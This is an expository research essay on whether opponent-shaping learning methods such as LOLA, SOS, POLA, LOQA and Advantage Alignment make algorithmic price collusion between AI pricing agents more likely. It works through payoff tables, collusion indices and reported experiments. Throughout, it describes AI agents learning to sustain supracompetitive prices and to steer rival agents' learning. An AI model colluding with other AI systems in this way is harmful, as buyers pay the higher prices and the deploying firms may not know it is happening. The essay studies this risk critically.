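# Do learning agents that anticipate each other's updates make collusion more likely?

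## Learning sellers, high prices and the meaning of collusion

When the pricing programs of competing firms settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to, the result is commonly called algorithmic collusion. Most research on it concerns programs that learn by trial and error and treat their competitors as part of the environment. AI researchers have also built learners that predict how another learner will change with experience and choose their own behaviour to steer that change to their advantage, a method called opponent shaping. Its inventors wanted self-interested agents to end up cooperating, and in simple games they often do. If competing sellers cooperated in the same way, buyers would pay higher prices.

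### The pricing dilemma

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two online sellers of the same books. Each firm's manager is unhappy with its profit margin and hands pricing to a program that tries out pricing rules and keeps those that earn the most. Neither manager knows that the other has done the same or understands how the program works. After a while, both prices settle at a higher level and both firms earn more. Pricing software is common in practice. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set prices for roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon.

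Harrington reduces the sellers' choice to two prices. In each cell below, the first number is seller A's profit and the second is seller B's.

| | B charges low | B charges high |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges low** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **A charges high** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

If B charges the low price, A earns 2 by also charging the low price and 1 by charging the high price. If B charges the high price, A earns 6 by undercutting and 4 by matching. The low price earns A more either way. B faces the same choice, so if each seller maximizes its own profit, both charge the low price and earn 2, although both would earn 4 at the high price. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

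In AI research, reaching the 4, 4 cell usually counts as success. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the shaping method LOLA, describes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as maximising social welfare, and offers the sum of all agents' rewards as one measure of it. In the pricing game, all the agents are sellers, and the table leaves out the customers who pay for their profits. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for building agents that cooperate well, lists harm to people outside the cooperating group among the possible harms of its own programme. This harm takes the form of collusion when those people had benefited from competition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Whether the sellers' conduct should be called cooperation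 or collusion depends on whether it harms someone outside the game.

### Measuring how far prices have risen

Real sellers can choose among many prices, and economists use two of them as benchmarks. At the Nash price, no seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

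*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market that many later studies have reused. Two sellers offer somewhat different products that cost 1 to supply. The Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises the sellers' combined profit by about 0.23 per potential customer, while buyers lose about 0.39, according to the standard formula for consumer surplus under that demand curve. The remaining 0.16 is lost because some customers stop buying.

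To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues use what later papers call the collusion index:

Δ = (profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Profit here means the average per seller, so Δ is 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. In Harrington's table the Nash profit is 2 and the monopoly profit is 4. Sellers who average 3.5 have a Δ of (3.5 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 0.75. They could reach that average by both charging the high price in three rounds out of four and the low price in the fourth, or by taking turns to undercut each other, so that each earns 6 in one round and 1 in the next.

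Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, compute their index from prices rather than profits, so its values can differ from Δ. In the simulated market just described, a price halfway between Nash and monopoly scores 0.5 on the price index but about 0.71 on Δ, because profit flattens out as the price nears the monopoly level. Small values of Δ may also mean very little. Calvano and colleagues note that when a program can choose only from a coarse grid of prices, rounding the Nash price up to the next available step produces a Δ of about 12 percent.

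### What holds the price up

Sellers can earn a high Δ for reasons that economists would not call collusion. Harrington gives the example of a government price floor, and Δ can also be high because pricing programs haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. Economists therefore define collusion by how firms sustain high prices. On Harrington's definition, firms collude when their strategies reward each firm for keeping to the supracompetitive price and punish it for departing from that price. He compares this to a contract that the parties must enforce themselves. For the threat of punishment to work, the penalty must outweigh the gain from undercutting, and the other firms must have an interest in carrying it out.

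This works only in a repeated game, in which the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before. Suppose both sellers charge the high price until one undercuts, and the low price forever after. The discount factor, γ, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that undercuts gains 2 immediately (6 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4), a loss worth 2γ/(1 − γ) today. Undercutting therefore does not increase its total discounted profit if γ is at least one half.

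Harrington also describes a milder rule, with one round of low prices and then a return to high ones. With the profits in the table, that punishment is slightly too lenient. The undercutter gains 2 now and loses 2 a round later, so undercutting is profitable for any seller that discounts the future at all. Two rounds of punishment are enough if γ exceeds about 0.62. A rival's price that falls after an undercut and later recovers is therefore evidence of deterrence only if the undercut cost more than it earned.

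Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy of this family. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move. With the profits above, two sellers using this strategy can sustain the high price if γ is at least two thirds. The folk theorem generalises this result. If players are patient enough, the repeated game has equilibria that produce almost any average payoffs that the game can generate and that leave each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. Permanent high prices can therefore be an equilibrium, and permanent low prices remain one too. Which of these outcomes a given pair of learning programs will find depends on how they learn, and Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) observe in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* that the theory does not predict it.

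Collusion is explicit when firms communicate and agree. It is tacit when they coordinate without an explicit agreement and raise profits at consumers' expense (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*). Competition law mostly targets the explicit kind. Pricing programs with no communication channel between them can only collude tacitly, though *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may blur for agents that communicate differently from humans.

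Not all papers use the strict definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Harrington but explicitly adopts the looser sense, in which algorithmic collusion means only supracompetitive prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists at least three different phenomena under that name, including the "spurious" collusion of programs that have no memory and so cannot punish anything.

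Experiments show the gap between the two senses. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the high prices and apparent retaliation found by Calvano and colleagues, but the best available deviation still raised the deviating seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average.

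Buyers pay the high price in either case, but the distinction matters for predicting whether that price will last. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop programs that grossly fail to optimise. If so, high prices that rest on a failure to learn should be fragile, and better learners should compete them away. That inference calls for caution, because *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that a supracompetitive price can persist among learning sellers using strategies that contain no punishment.

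### The naive learner

A program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that fix the policy. The simplest policy for the pricing game has one parameter, the probability of charging the high price. Write x for A's probability and y for B's. From Harrington's table, A's expected profit in a single round is

V = 2 − x + 4y − xy

The gradient of V with respect to x is the rate at which A's profit changes as x rises, which here is −(1 + y). A gradient step adds α times the gradient to x, where α is the step size. This moves x a short way in the direction that raises profit.

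Both sellers start at 0.5, with α at 0.1. A's gradient is −1.5, so x falls from 0.5 to 0.35. If B had stayed at 0.5, A's expected profit would have risen from 3.25 to about 3.48. But B makes the same calculation and also moves to 0.35, so both sellers earn about 2.93. Further steps take both probabilities to zero and both profits to 2.

A program that learns in this way is a naive learner, meaning that it improves its own payoff while treating the other agents as fixed. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) similarly describes naive learners as treating other agents as a static part of the environment between updates. This assumption is false whenever the other agents are learning too. A's profit rises at a rate of 4 − x as y rises, which is more than A can gain from any change to x, but a naive learner ignores the possibility that its own behaviour might raise y.

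A naive learner can still end up with a clever policy, because "naive" describes only how it learns. If A remembers one round, its policy has five parameters, which are the probabilities of charging the high price at the start and after each of the four possible pairs of prices. Tit-for-tat is one setting of these parameters, so a naive learner could happen to learn it and from then on punish undercutting without ever having modelled how its rival learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues studied, naive learners mostly ended in mutual defection. But the programs of Calvano and colleagues, which learn by trial and error using Q-learning and also treat the rival's price as part of the environment, mostly ended up charging well above the Nash price.

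### Three things to anticipate

Talk of agents that anticipate each other runs together abilities with quite different effects on prices.

An agent may predict its rival's next action. In fictitious play, an old method in game theory, the agent assumes that its rival will keep choosing each action as often as it has in the past. In the two-price game, if A considers only the rival's price tomorrow, even a perfect forecast doesn't change A's choice, because the low price is the best reply to either price.

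An agent may instead predict its rival's reaction rule, treating it as fixed and beyond the agent's influence. This can raise prices. If A works out that B will always play tit-for-tat, and A values the next round at least two thirds as much as the present one, A does best to charge the high price. The ordinary theory of collusion assumes this kind of foresight, since each firm sees that its price today affects its rivals' prices tomorrow.

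Or an agent may predict the rival's learning update. B's rule changes as it learns, and its parameters next week depend on the profits it earns this week, which depend partly on A's prices. A can simply forecast B's new parameters, take them as given and choose the best reply, an approach that Foerster and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Zhang and Lesser. Of these approaches, only LOLA is opponent shaping, because A also considers how a change in its own parameters would alter B's next update, and chooses its own parameters partly for that effect.

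*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) orders learning algorithms by how they cope with opponents that change. The simplest ignore the change. More sophisticated ones include some that fit a model of the opponent and revise it when the opponent's behaviour shifts, and the most sophisticated reason about what the opponent expects of them. An algorithm can rank high in this ordering without trying to influence what the opponent learns.

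It may not be possible to distinguish these cases from price records alone. Suppose B cuts its price, A cuts in reply, and a few days later both are back at the old level. A may have followed a fixed rule that punishes cuts, or it may have lowered its price so that B's next update would make B less inclined to cut again. If B's developers froze its parameters, an agent following the fixed rule would still punish cuts, but an agent that cut its price only to influence B's learning would no longer have a reason to do so.

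To tell whether this kind of anticipation makes collusion more likely, we need to compare the prices shaping agents charge with those naive learners would charge in the same market. High prices among shaping agents are weak evidence on their own, because naive learners sometimes reach supracompetitive prices too. Whether developers could detect the collusion is a separate question. Harrington's two managers each saw their program raise profits, as intended, and neither knew that the other firm had one.

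## How a learner differentiates through its rival's next step

LOLA adds one term to a naive learner's update that accounts for how the learner's behaviour affects the rival's next step. With that term, pairs of agents learned to cooperate where they would otherwise have defected. Most later shaping methods keep some version of the term.

### The shaping term

Write θ₁ for an agent's parameters, θ₂ for its rival's, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the gradient with respect to θ₁, and ∇₂ for the gradient with respect to θ₂. A naive learner climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with the update

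θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁

A LOLA agent instead climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the rival has taken one more learning step. Foerster and colleagues assume that the rival is a naive learner, which gives

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the step size that the LOLA agent assumes for its rival. It need not equal the step size that the rival really uses. The rival's payoff depends on what the agent does, so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, and the agent can influence it. For small steps, a first-order expansion gives

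V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

Both factors of the product on the right depend on θ₁, so differentiating produces three terms:

∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

The first term is the naive gradient and the last is the shaping term. Within the shaping term, ∇₂V₁ is the rate at which the agent's payoff changes as the rival's parameters change. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the rival's gradient, and so the direction in which it learns, shifts when the agent changes its behaviour. Their product points towards the change in the agent's behaviour that would make the rival's next step more profitable for the agent.

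The middle term corrects for where the rival is about to be, taking its step as given. Foerster and colleagues dropped it because they wanted the rule to concentrate on shaping, and left its effect to later work. Their update is therefore

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) calls the middle term "anticipate" and the last one "shape", and studies a bargaining game in which both are easy to compute. A proposer divides 10 dollars, either evenly or by keeping 8 and offering the responder 2. The responder always accepts the fair split but can refuse the unfair one, in which case both get nothing. Let f be the probability of a fair offer and a the probability that the responder accepts an unfair one. The responder's expected payoff is 5f + 2(1 − f)a and the proposer's is 5f + 8(1 − f)a.

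Suppose f and a both start at 0.5. The responder's naive gradient is 2(1 − f) = 1, so a naive responder accepts unfair offers more and more often. The responder gains 5 − 2a = 4 per unit of f, and each unit of a lowers the proposer's gradient by 8, so the shaping term is 4 × (−8) × η = −32η. With η at 0.1, the shaping term is −3.2 and the middle term is only −0.2. The shaping term outweighs the naive gradient, so the responder starts to refuse unfair offers. Refusals make fair offers relatively more profitable for the proposer, which learns to make them.

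The formula does not inherently favour cooperation. In the single-round pricing game, the shaping term pushes a seller towards the low price, because charging the high price more often would make undercutting more profitable for its rival. With memory, an agent can respond to what its rival did earlier. The rival's gradient tilts towards cooperation if the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after the rival cooperates, and towards defection if the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after the rival defects. Because the agent benefits from the rival's cooperation, the shaping term raises the agent's probability of cooperating after cooperation and lowers its probability of cooperating after defection, which moves its policy towards tit-for-tat.

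### The 2017 experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other agent received −3. The agents remembered only the previous round, discounted the future by a factor of 0.96 and computed their gradients exactly.

Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average return of −1.98 per round, almost the same as the payoff from permanent defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. By the paper's measure, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 percent and naive learners with a probability of 21 percent. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, their average return would have been about −1.8, so the 21 percent can't be the share of naive pairs that cooperated. When the agents had to estimate their gradients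 from sampled games, the LOLA pairs' return fell to −1.17 and their tit-for-tat probability to 66 percent.

The same paper includes matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Naive learners failed to settle, while LOLA agents converged on the only equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time.

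Foerster and colleagues also ran a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms, including ordinary Q-learning and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which changes its step size depending on whether it is winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA earned the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and ranked in the middle in matching pennies.

For competing firms, the most important comparison is between agents that use different rules. The table gives an agent's average return per round in the prisoner's dilemma.

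| Own rule | Rival is naive | Rival uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent that switches from naive learning to LOLA gains 0.71 if its rival is naive and 0.50 if its rival already uses LOLA. A firm facing these payoffs would adopt LOLA whatever its competitor did, without any agreement. The competitor would have little reason to object, because a naive agent's return also rises, from −1.99 to −1.54, when its rival switches.

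Foerster and colleagues then tested whether an agent could gain by assuming that its rival uses LOLA, a rule they called second-order LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, the second-order agent earned −1.17, while another ordinary LOLA agent earned −1.04. So in this game, two firms that both used LOLA would have no reason to switch to either of the other two rules. The agents in these comparisons had exact gradients and direct access to each other's parameters, which competing firms would not normally have.

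### What a LOLA agent has to know

A LOLA agent needs four things that a naive learner can do without:

- The rival's payoff function, because the shaping term contains the gradient of V₂. A seller would have to know its rival's costs as well as the demand for the rival's product.
- The rival's current parameters, or a model of its policy.
- The rival's learning rule and step size. The formula above assumes gradient ascent at rate η.
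- Second derivatives of the rival's payoff. Estimates of these from sampled play are noisy, and the agents that learned from samples in 2017 used batches of 4,000 parallel episodes. A real seller has one market history, unless it also builds a simulator.

Foerster and colleagues tried to relax the second requirement. Their agents watched the rival's moves, found the policy parameters that made those moves most likely, and used them in the update. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid and collect coins of either colour. Collecting any coin earns an agent 1 point, but collecting one of the other agent's colour also takes 2 points from that agent. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 percent when they had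 to infer them.

Those Coin Game figures have not held up. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe them as irreproducible and report that the original code contained bugs, one of which settled every tie in favour of the red agent. In their corrected version, which also used a later variant of LOLA and a different neural network, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect. Zhao and colleagues did reproduce the prisoner's dilemma results, which are sounder.

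### When both agents try to shape

LOLA assumes that the rival is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. This error does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which it leaves both agents worse off.

In the Tandem game, two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and choose how hard to pedal, x and y. Each finds it easier to pedal forwards, but they move coherently only if one pedals backwards as the other pedals forwards. Their payoffs are

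V₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their payoffs there add up to 0. The highest total the riders could reach is ½, at x + y = ½. At the naive resting point, raising y lowers the first rider's payoff at a rate of 2 per unit, and raising x lowers the second rider's gradient at the same rate. The first rider's shaping term is therefore (−2)(−2)η, or 4η. Because this term is positive, the first rider pedals harder to make the second ease off. The second rider makes the same calculation, so neither eases off.

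With the middle term restored, two LOLA agents can settle only where x + y = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η). At η = 0.1 the sum is 4/3, which is further from the joint optimum than the sum naive learning reaches, and the riders' payoffs average −4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". It resembles two firms each raising output because it expects the other to cut back.

Letcher and colleagues trace the fault to the shaping term. An agent that drops that term and keeps the other two follows Zhang and Lesser's forecasting rule, now known as LookAhead. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges locally to stable fixed points (roughly, points where every agent's own gradient is zero and small disturbances die out). But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so forecasting a rival's update is not enough to produce cooperation there.

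Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. It keeps p small enough that the full update never points against the LookAhead direction, and p shrinks towards zero as the naive gradient vanishes. SOS keeps LookAhead's convergence guarantee for sufficiently small steps. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of SOS agents mostly played tit-for-tat and cooperated about as reliably as pairs of LOLA agents, with almost identical average results over 300 runs.

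In the Tandem game, SOS raised the average payoff from −4/9 to 0, which returned the riders to the naive outcome but left them short of the joint optimum. Its convergence guarantee also doesn't establish whether agents will collude, because permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma too.

Firms might not choose SOS, the stable method. Hutter paired LOLA and SOS agents in the Tandem game and found that LOLA exploits SOS. Each deployer does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, but both would do better if both chose SOS, so the choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. When deployers adopt LOLA without coordinating, their joint payoff falls in this game, whereas it rose in the 2017 comparison. Firms can therefore have a strong incentive to install a shaping agent whether shaping helps or hurts them as a group.

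The arrogance may come from the false belief that the rival is naive. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *COLA*. One could correct the belief level by level, so that second-order LOLA models its rival as a LOLA learner, third-order LOLA models its rival as a second-order one, and so on. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, this process never settles, and the predicted steps roughly double with each level. COLA (Consistent LOLA) avoids the regress by training two neural networks, one for each agent's update, until each network's output is the right response to the other's.

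Willi and colleagues prove that agents with consistent beliefs can still leave the stable fixed points of the Tandem game, and their experiments confirm it. Both agents overshoot even though each correctly predicts that the other will shape it.

Whether COLA agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma depended on the look-ahead rate. At a rate of 0.03, COLA and the methods compared with it all ended in mutual defection. At a rate of 1, COLA agents learned a strategy similar to tit-for-tat but noisier, and earned close to the best joint payoff. This strategy is also noisier than LOLA's, but COLA converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates in the games tested. COLA still assumes that an agent has access to its rival's payoff function, parameters and gradients.

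### Opponents that can predict each other

Repetition and transparency can each make a rival's cooperation depend on one's own. Hutter studies agents that play a prisoner's dilemma only once before each update but can predict how the other will act against them. If both agents always based their choices on predictions of each other, the predictions would never end, so each must choose independently with a probability of at least one in a thousand. An agent's policy consists of this probability and its chances of cooperating when it chooses independently, when it predicts cooperation and when it predicts defection.

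Naive learners always ended up defecting, even though their policies allowed for conditional cooperation. LOLA agents cooperated almost every time when they assumed a look-ahead rate about three times the rival's actual step size. These pairs scored 29.8 on average, compared with 30 for full cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. Agents defected when their look-ahead rates were much smaller, and cooperated less reliably when the rates were much larger. SOS gave similar results. An agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 gained no advantage on average over one with a rate of 1, so deployers have little reason to keep raising the rate in this game.

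In another experiment, Hutter started the agents close to a policy of conditional cooperation. Naive learners cooperated at first, but their cooperation decayed after a few hundred updates. Against a rival that almost always reciprocates, unconditional cooperation scores slightly higher than careful reciprocity, so naive agents gradually stop making their cooperation conditional, and defection then becomes advantageous. In LOLA agents, the shaping term counteracts this drift toward unconditional cooperation, and cooperation lasted for all 1,000 updates. Shaping can therefore preserve cooperation that naive learners would lose, even when it didn't help create that cooperation.

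The result was different in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Hutter's version, each driver gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. When both learners were naive, one always yielded to the other, so their average payoff was 20. LOLA and SOS agents that used the first-order approximation and a high look-ahead rate both went straight, because each predicted that going straight would make the other swerve.

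Whether LOLA agents crash in chicken depends partly on whether they approximate the objective or differentiate it exactly. With the exact objective, both agents were most likely to swerve at intermediate look-ahead rates. Willi and colleagues likewise found that approximate LOLA and SOS agents crash at high look-ahead rates, while exact LOLA and COLA agents swerve. Firms face something like chicken when several arrangements would be profitable and each firm prefers a different one, so shaping each other's learning may lead to a costly fight.

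### Larger policies and inferred rivals

The agents in most of these experiments had a handful of parameters. A pricing program built on a neural network might have thousands or millions, and LOLA does much worse with neural networks. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA's result depends on how the policy is parameterized. Two networks that behave identically but have different weights can behave quite differently after one LOLA update.

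Using the prisoner's dilemma used in 2017, Zhao and colleagues showed that whether LOLA agents cooperate depends on how their policies are parameterized. With a separate parameter for each remembered situation, the agents always cooperated after mutual cooperation. With a small neural network, they did so only 41 percent of the time. When the researchers re-expressed the original parameters in new coordinates, the agents never cooperated after mutual cooperation, even though every possible policy was still available.

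This dependence on parameters is worse when an agent has to infer its rival's policy, because many sets of parameters produce the same behaviour and the agent cannot tell which one its rival uses. Zhao and colleagues address this with proximal LOLA (POLA), which measures the size of an update by how much it changes behaviour. The agent minimises its expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from its current policy, and assumes that its rival does the same. In POLA's ideal form, sets of parameters that produce the same behaviour before an update also produce the same behaviour after it. The ideal form usually takes too much computation, so the experiments use approximations with many small gradient steps.

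POLA made cooperation in self-play clearly more reliable. In the game with one round of memory, POLA agents using neural networks cooperated 99 percent of the time after mutual cooperation. When Zhao and colleagues gave the agents memory of the whole game, LOLA agents often learned to defect permanently, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against a program that always defected. POLA agents behaved much the same when they had to infer the rival's policy from its moves. In the corrected Coin Game, they cooperated only slightly less when they had to do this.

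This removes a practical obstacle to shaping between separately owned agents, since a competitor's parameters would normally be secret, but other obstacles remain. The agents that inferred their rival's policy still used its rewards to learn how it valued each situation, and they observed 200 batches of 2,000 games between updates. They also ran their imagined updates in a simulator with the correct rules. Zhao and colleagues list pricing among the possible harms of their method, and say that reciprocal cooperation between pricing algorithms would amount to collusion.

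### Shaping without an imagined update

POLA agents still have to simulate their rival's learning, which takes time and memory. *LOQA* (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness; Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) replaces the simulated step with an assumption about how the rival chooses. It assumes that the rival follows a fixed formula, taking an action more often the higher its action value, which is the total payoff the rival can expect after taking that action. The agent's own policy affects those values. If the agent defects more often after the rival defects, defection becomes less valuable to the rival, and the rival should choose it less.

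An agent can estimate this influence from games it has already played, using only first derivatives. It no longer needs to know the rival's step size or predict its parameters, but it does need the rival's rewards. The method assumes that the rival chooses its actions using something like action values. The original version handles only a limited set of discrete actions, so a seller could use it with a fixed list of prices.

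In the standard Coin Game, on a three-by-three grid, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points against each other, where full cooperation earns 0.35. They lost only 0.05 on average to a program that always defected. POLA did about as well against that program but took eight hours to train, while LOQA took two. The difference grew on larger grids, where an agent must plan several moves to retaliate. Every LOQA run met a demanding standard for both cooperation and resistance to exploitation on grids up to six by six, and one run fell short at seven by seven, whereas no POLA run met the standard on any grid larger than three by three. LOQA agents therefore learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably on the larger grids, although the test had only three runs per method.

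Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that once both agents cooperated almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma, the training data contained few defections, and the agents gradually became less likely to retaliate. The strict definition of collusion requires a credible punishment, so such a pair would become harder to classify the longer it cooperated.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea further. An action's advantage is the amount by which it does better than the agent's average from the same situation. Write A₁(t) for the agent's advantage at time t and A₂(t) for its rival's. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if A₁(t) is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

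A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t)

where S(t) is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages in the game, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. If the game has gone well for the agent, S(t) is positive and the extra term favours actions that help the rival. If it has gone badly, the term favours actions that hurt the rival. Suppose S(t) is 2, βγ is 0.5, and an action costs the agent 0.5 but gives the rival an advantage of 1. The total is −0.5 + 1, or 0.5, so the agent learns to take the action more often despite its immediate cost.

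The update looks like a rule for reciprocity, and Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has almost the same form. LOLA's shaping term also reduces to products of the two agents' advantages, under a technical condition on the rival's policy. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so it would not push sellers away from a competitive equilibrium they had already reached. The effect of this kind of shaping on prices therefore depends on what happens earlier in learning.

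In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents with full memory consistently learned something close to tit-for-tat, and in the Coin Game they performed much like LOQA agents. The main advance was that the method works in a wider range of games, including those with more than two agents and those with continuous actions, which matters for pricing because prices are close to continuous. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out the general form, which adds one alignment term for each rival and can be used with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

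Duque and colleagues tested a seven-player game in which agents harvest apples that stop growing back if the players pick too many. Five copies of an agent trained with Advantage Alignment played alongside two agents that over-harvested. The trained copies scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and the best alternative scored 0.94. The researchers followed contest rules and reported the best of ten training runs, so the score shows that restraint is possible in a larger group but is weak evidence of how often training produces it.

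The method still requires information about the rival, as another of their experiments, a negotiation game, shows. Two agents divide items that each values differently, and in the original game each knows only its own values. Duque and colleagues made both agents' values public because their method uses the rival's value function and would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary PPO agents. A seller using the method would need a comparable estimate of what each outcome is worth to its competitor.

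## When anticipation raises prices and when it lowers them

Most of the agents that learned to cooperate could base their behaviour on information such as the last round or a prediction of the rival's move. A simpler seller picks one price or quantity and keeps it until its next update, so it cannot reward or punish its rival. Any change that LOLA makes to that choice therefore comes from anticipation alone. With linear demand, LOLA sellers that choose prices charge more than naive sellers would, while LOLA sellers that choose quantities produce more, which lowers the market price.

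### Sellers that choose prices

In a textbook model, two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost nothing to supply. If seller 1 charges p₁ and seller 2 charges p₂, seller 1 sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ units, and seller 2's demand has the same form. *Oligopoly Theory Made Simple* (Dixon, 2007) uses this model to compare ways of competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linear form in the theory behind its experiments with language-model sellers. The LOLA figures below are new calculations, not experimental results.

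Seller 1's profit is V₁ = p₁(1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂), and its naive gradient is 1 − 2p₁ + 0.5p₂. Both gradients are zero at the Nash price of 0.667, where each seller earns 0.444. Each would earn 0.5 at the monopoly price of 1.00. Naive sellers that take small steps converge to the Nash price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a 1991 proof by Milgrom and Roberts that best-response learning and fictitious play also converge to this price when demand is linear.

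The shaping term multiplies two effects. Each unit that the rival adds to its price raises seller 1's profit by 0.5p₁, because some of the rival's customers switch. Each unit that seller 1 adds to its own price raises the rival's gradient by 0.5, because the rival can then charge more without losing as many customers. The shaping term is therefore 0.25ηp₁, which is positive, so it pushes the price up. Two LOLA sellers settle where

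1 − 2p + 0.5p + 0.25ηp = 0, or p = 1/(1.5 − 0.25η)

In this market a seller's gradient is twice the distance to its best reply, so a seller with a look-ahead rate of η = 0.5 assumes that its rival will move all the way to its best reply. Both sellers then charge 0.727, about 9 percent above the Nash price, and each earns 0.463. The collusion index Δ is about 0.33. Buyers lose 0.079 in consumer surplus, more than twice what the two sellers gain together. If each seller assumes that its rival will move only a tenth of the way (η = 0.05), the price is 0.672 and Δ is about 0.03.

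If only seller 1 uses LOLA, with η at 0.5, and seller 2 is naive, seller 1 settles at 0.714 and seller 2 at 0.679. Economists would predict the same prices if seller 1 were a Stackelberg leader, a player that commits first, knowing that the other will respond. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *The Danger Of Arrogance* that one can derive LOLA from the leader's problem by replacing the follower's best reply with a single gradient step. The match is not usually exact. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that LOLA's resting points need not be Stackelberg equilibria, and that a closer match requires scaling the rival's step by the curvature of its payoff. In this example that curvature is the same at every price, so a fixed η of 0.5 gives the required scaling.

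The leader earns 0.446 and the follower 0.460, compared with 0.444 each in the Nash equilibrium. Both gain, but the follower gains more because it can undercut a rival that has raised its price. Dixon credits Gal-Or (1986) with the general result that moving second is better than moving first in games where each player's best reply rises with the other's action.

### Sellers that choose quantities

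In the other standard model, which goes back to Cournot in 1838, each seller decides how much to produce and the market sets the price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) associates this model with goods that firms must produce long before they sell them, and price competition with goods whose supply can quickly follow demand. Firms that post prices can still fit the quantity model. Dixon describes a 1983 model by Kreps and Scheinkman in which firms choose their capacity and then compete on price, with the same result as if they had chosen quantities, although this depends on which customers the cheaper firm serves first.

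Let the market price be 1 − q₁ − q₂, again with no costs. At the Nash outcome each seller produces one third, the price is 0.333 and each earns 0.111. Each extra unit the rival produces now lowers seller 1's profit by q₁, and each extra unit seller 1 produces lowers the rival's gradient by 1. Both effects are negative, so the shaping term is +ηq₁, which pushes output up. Two LOLA sellers each settle at q = 1/(3 − η).

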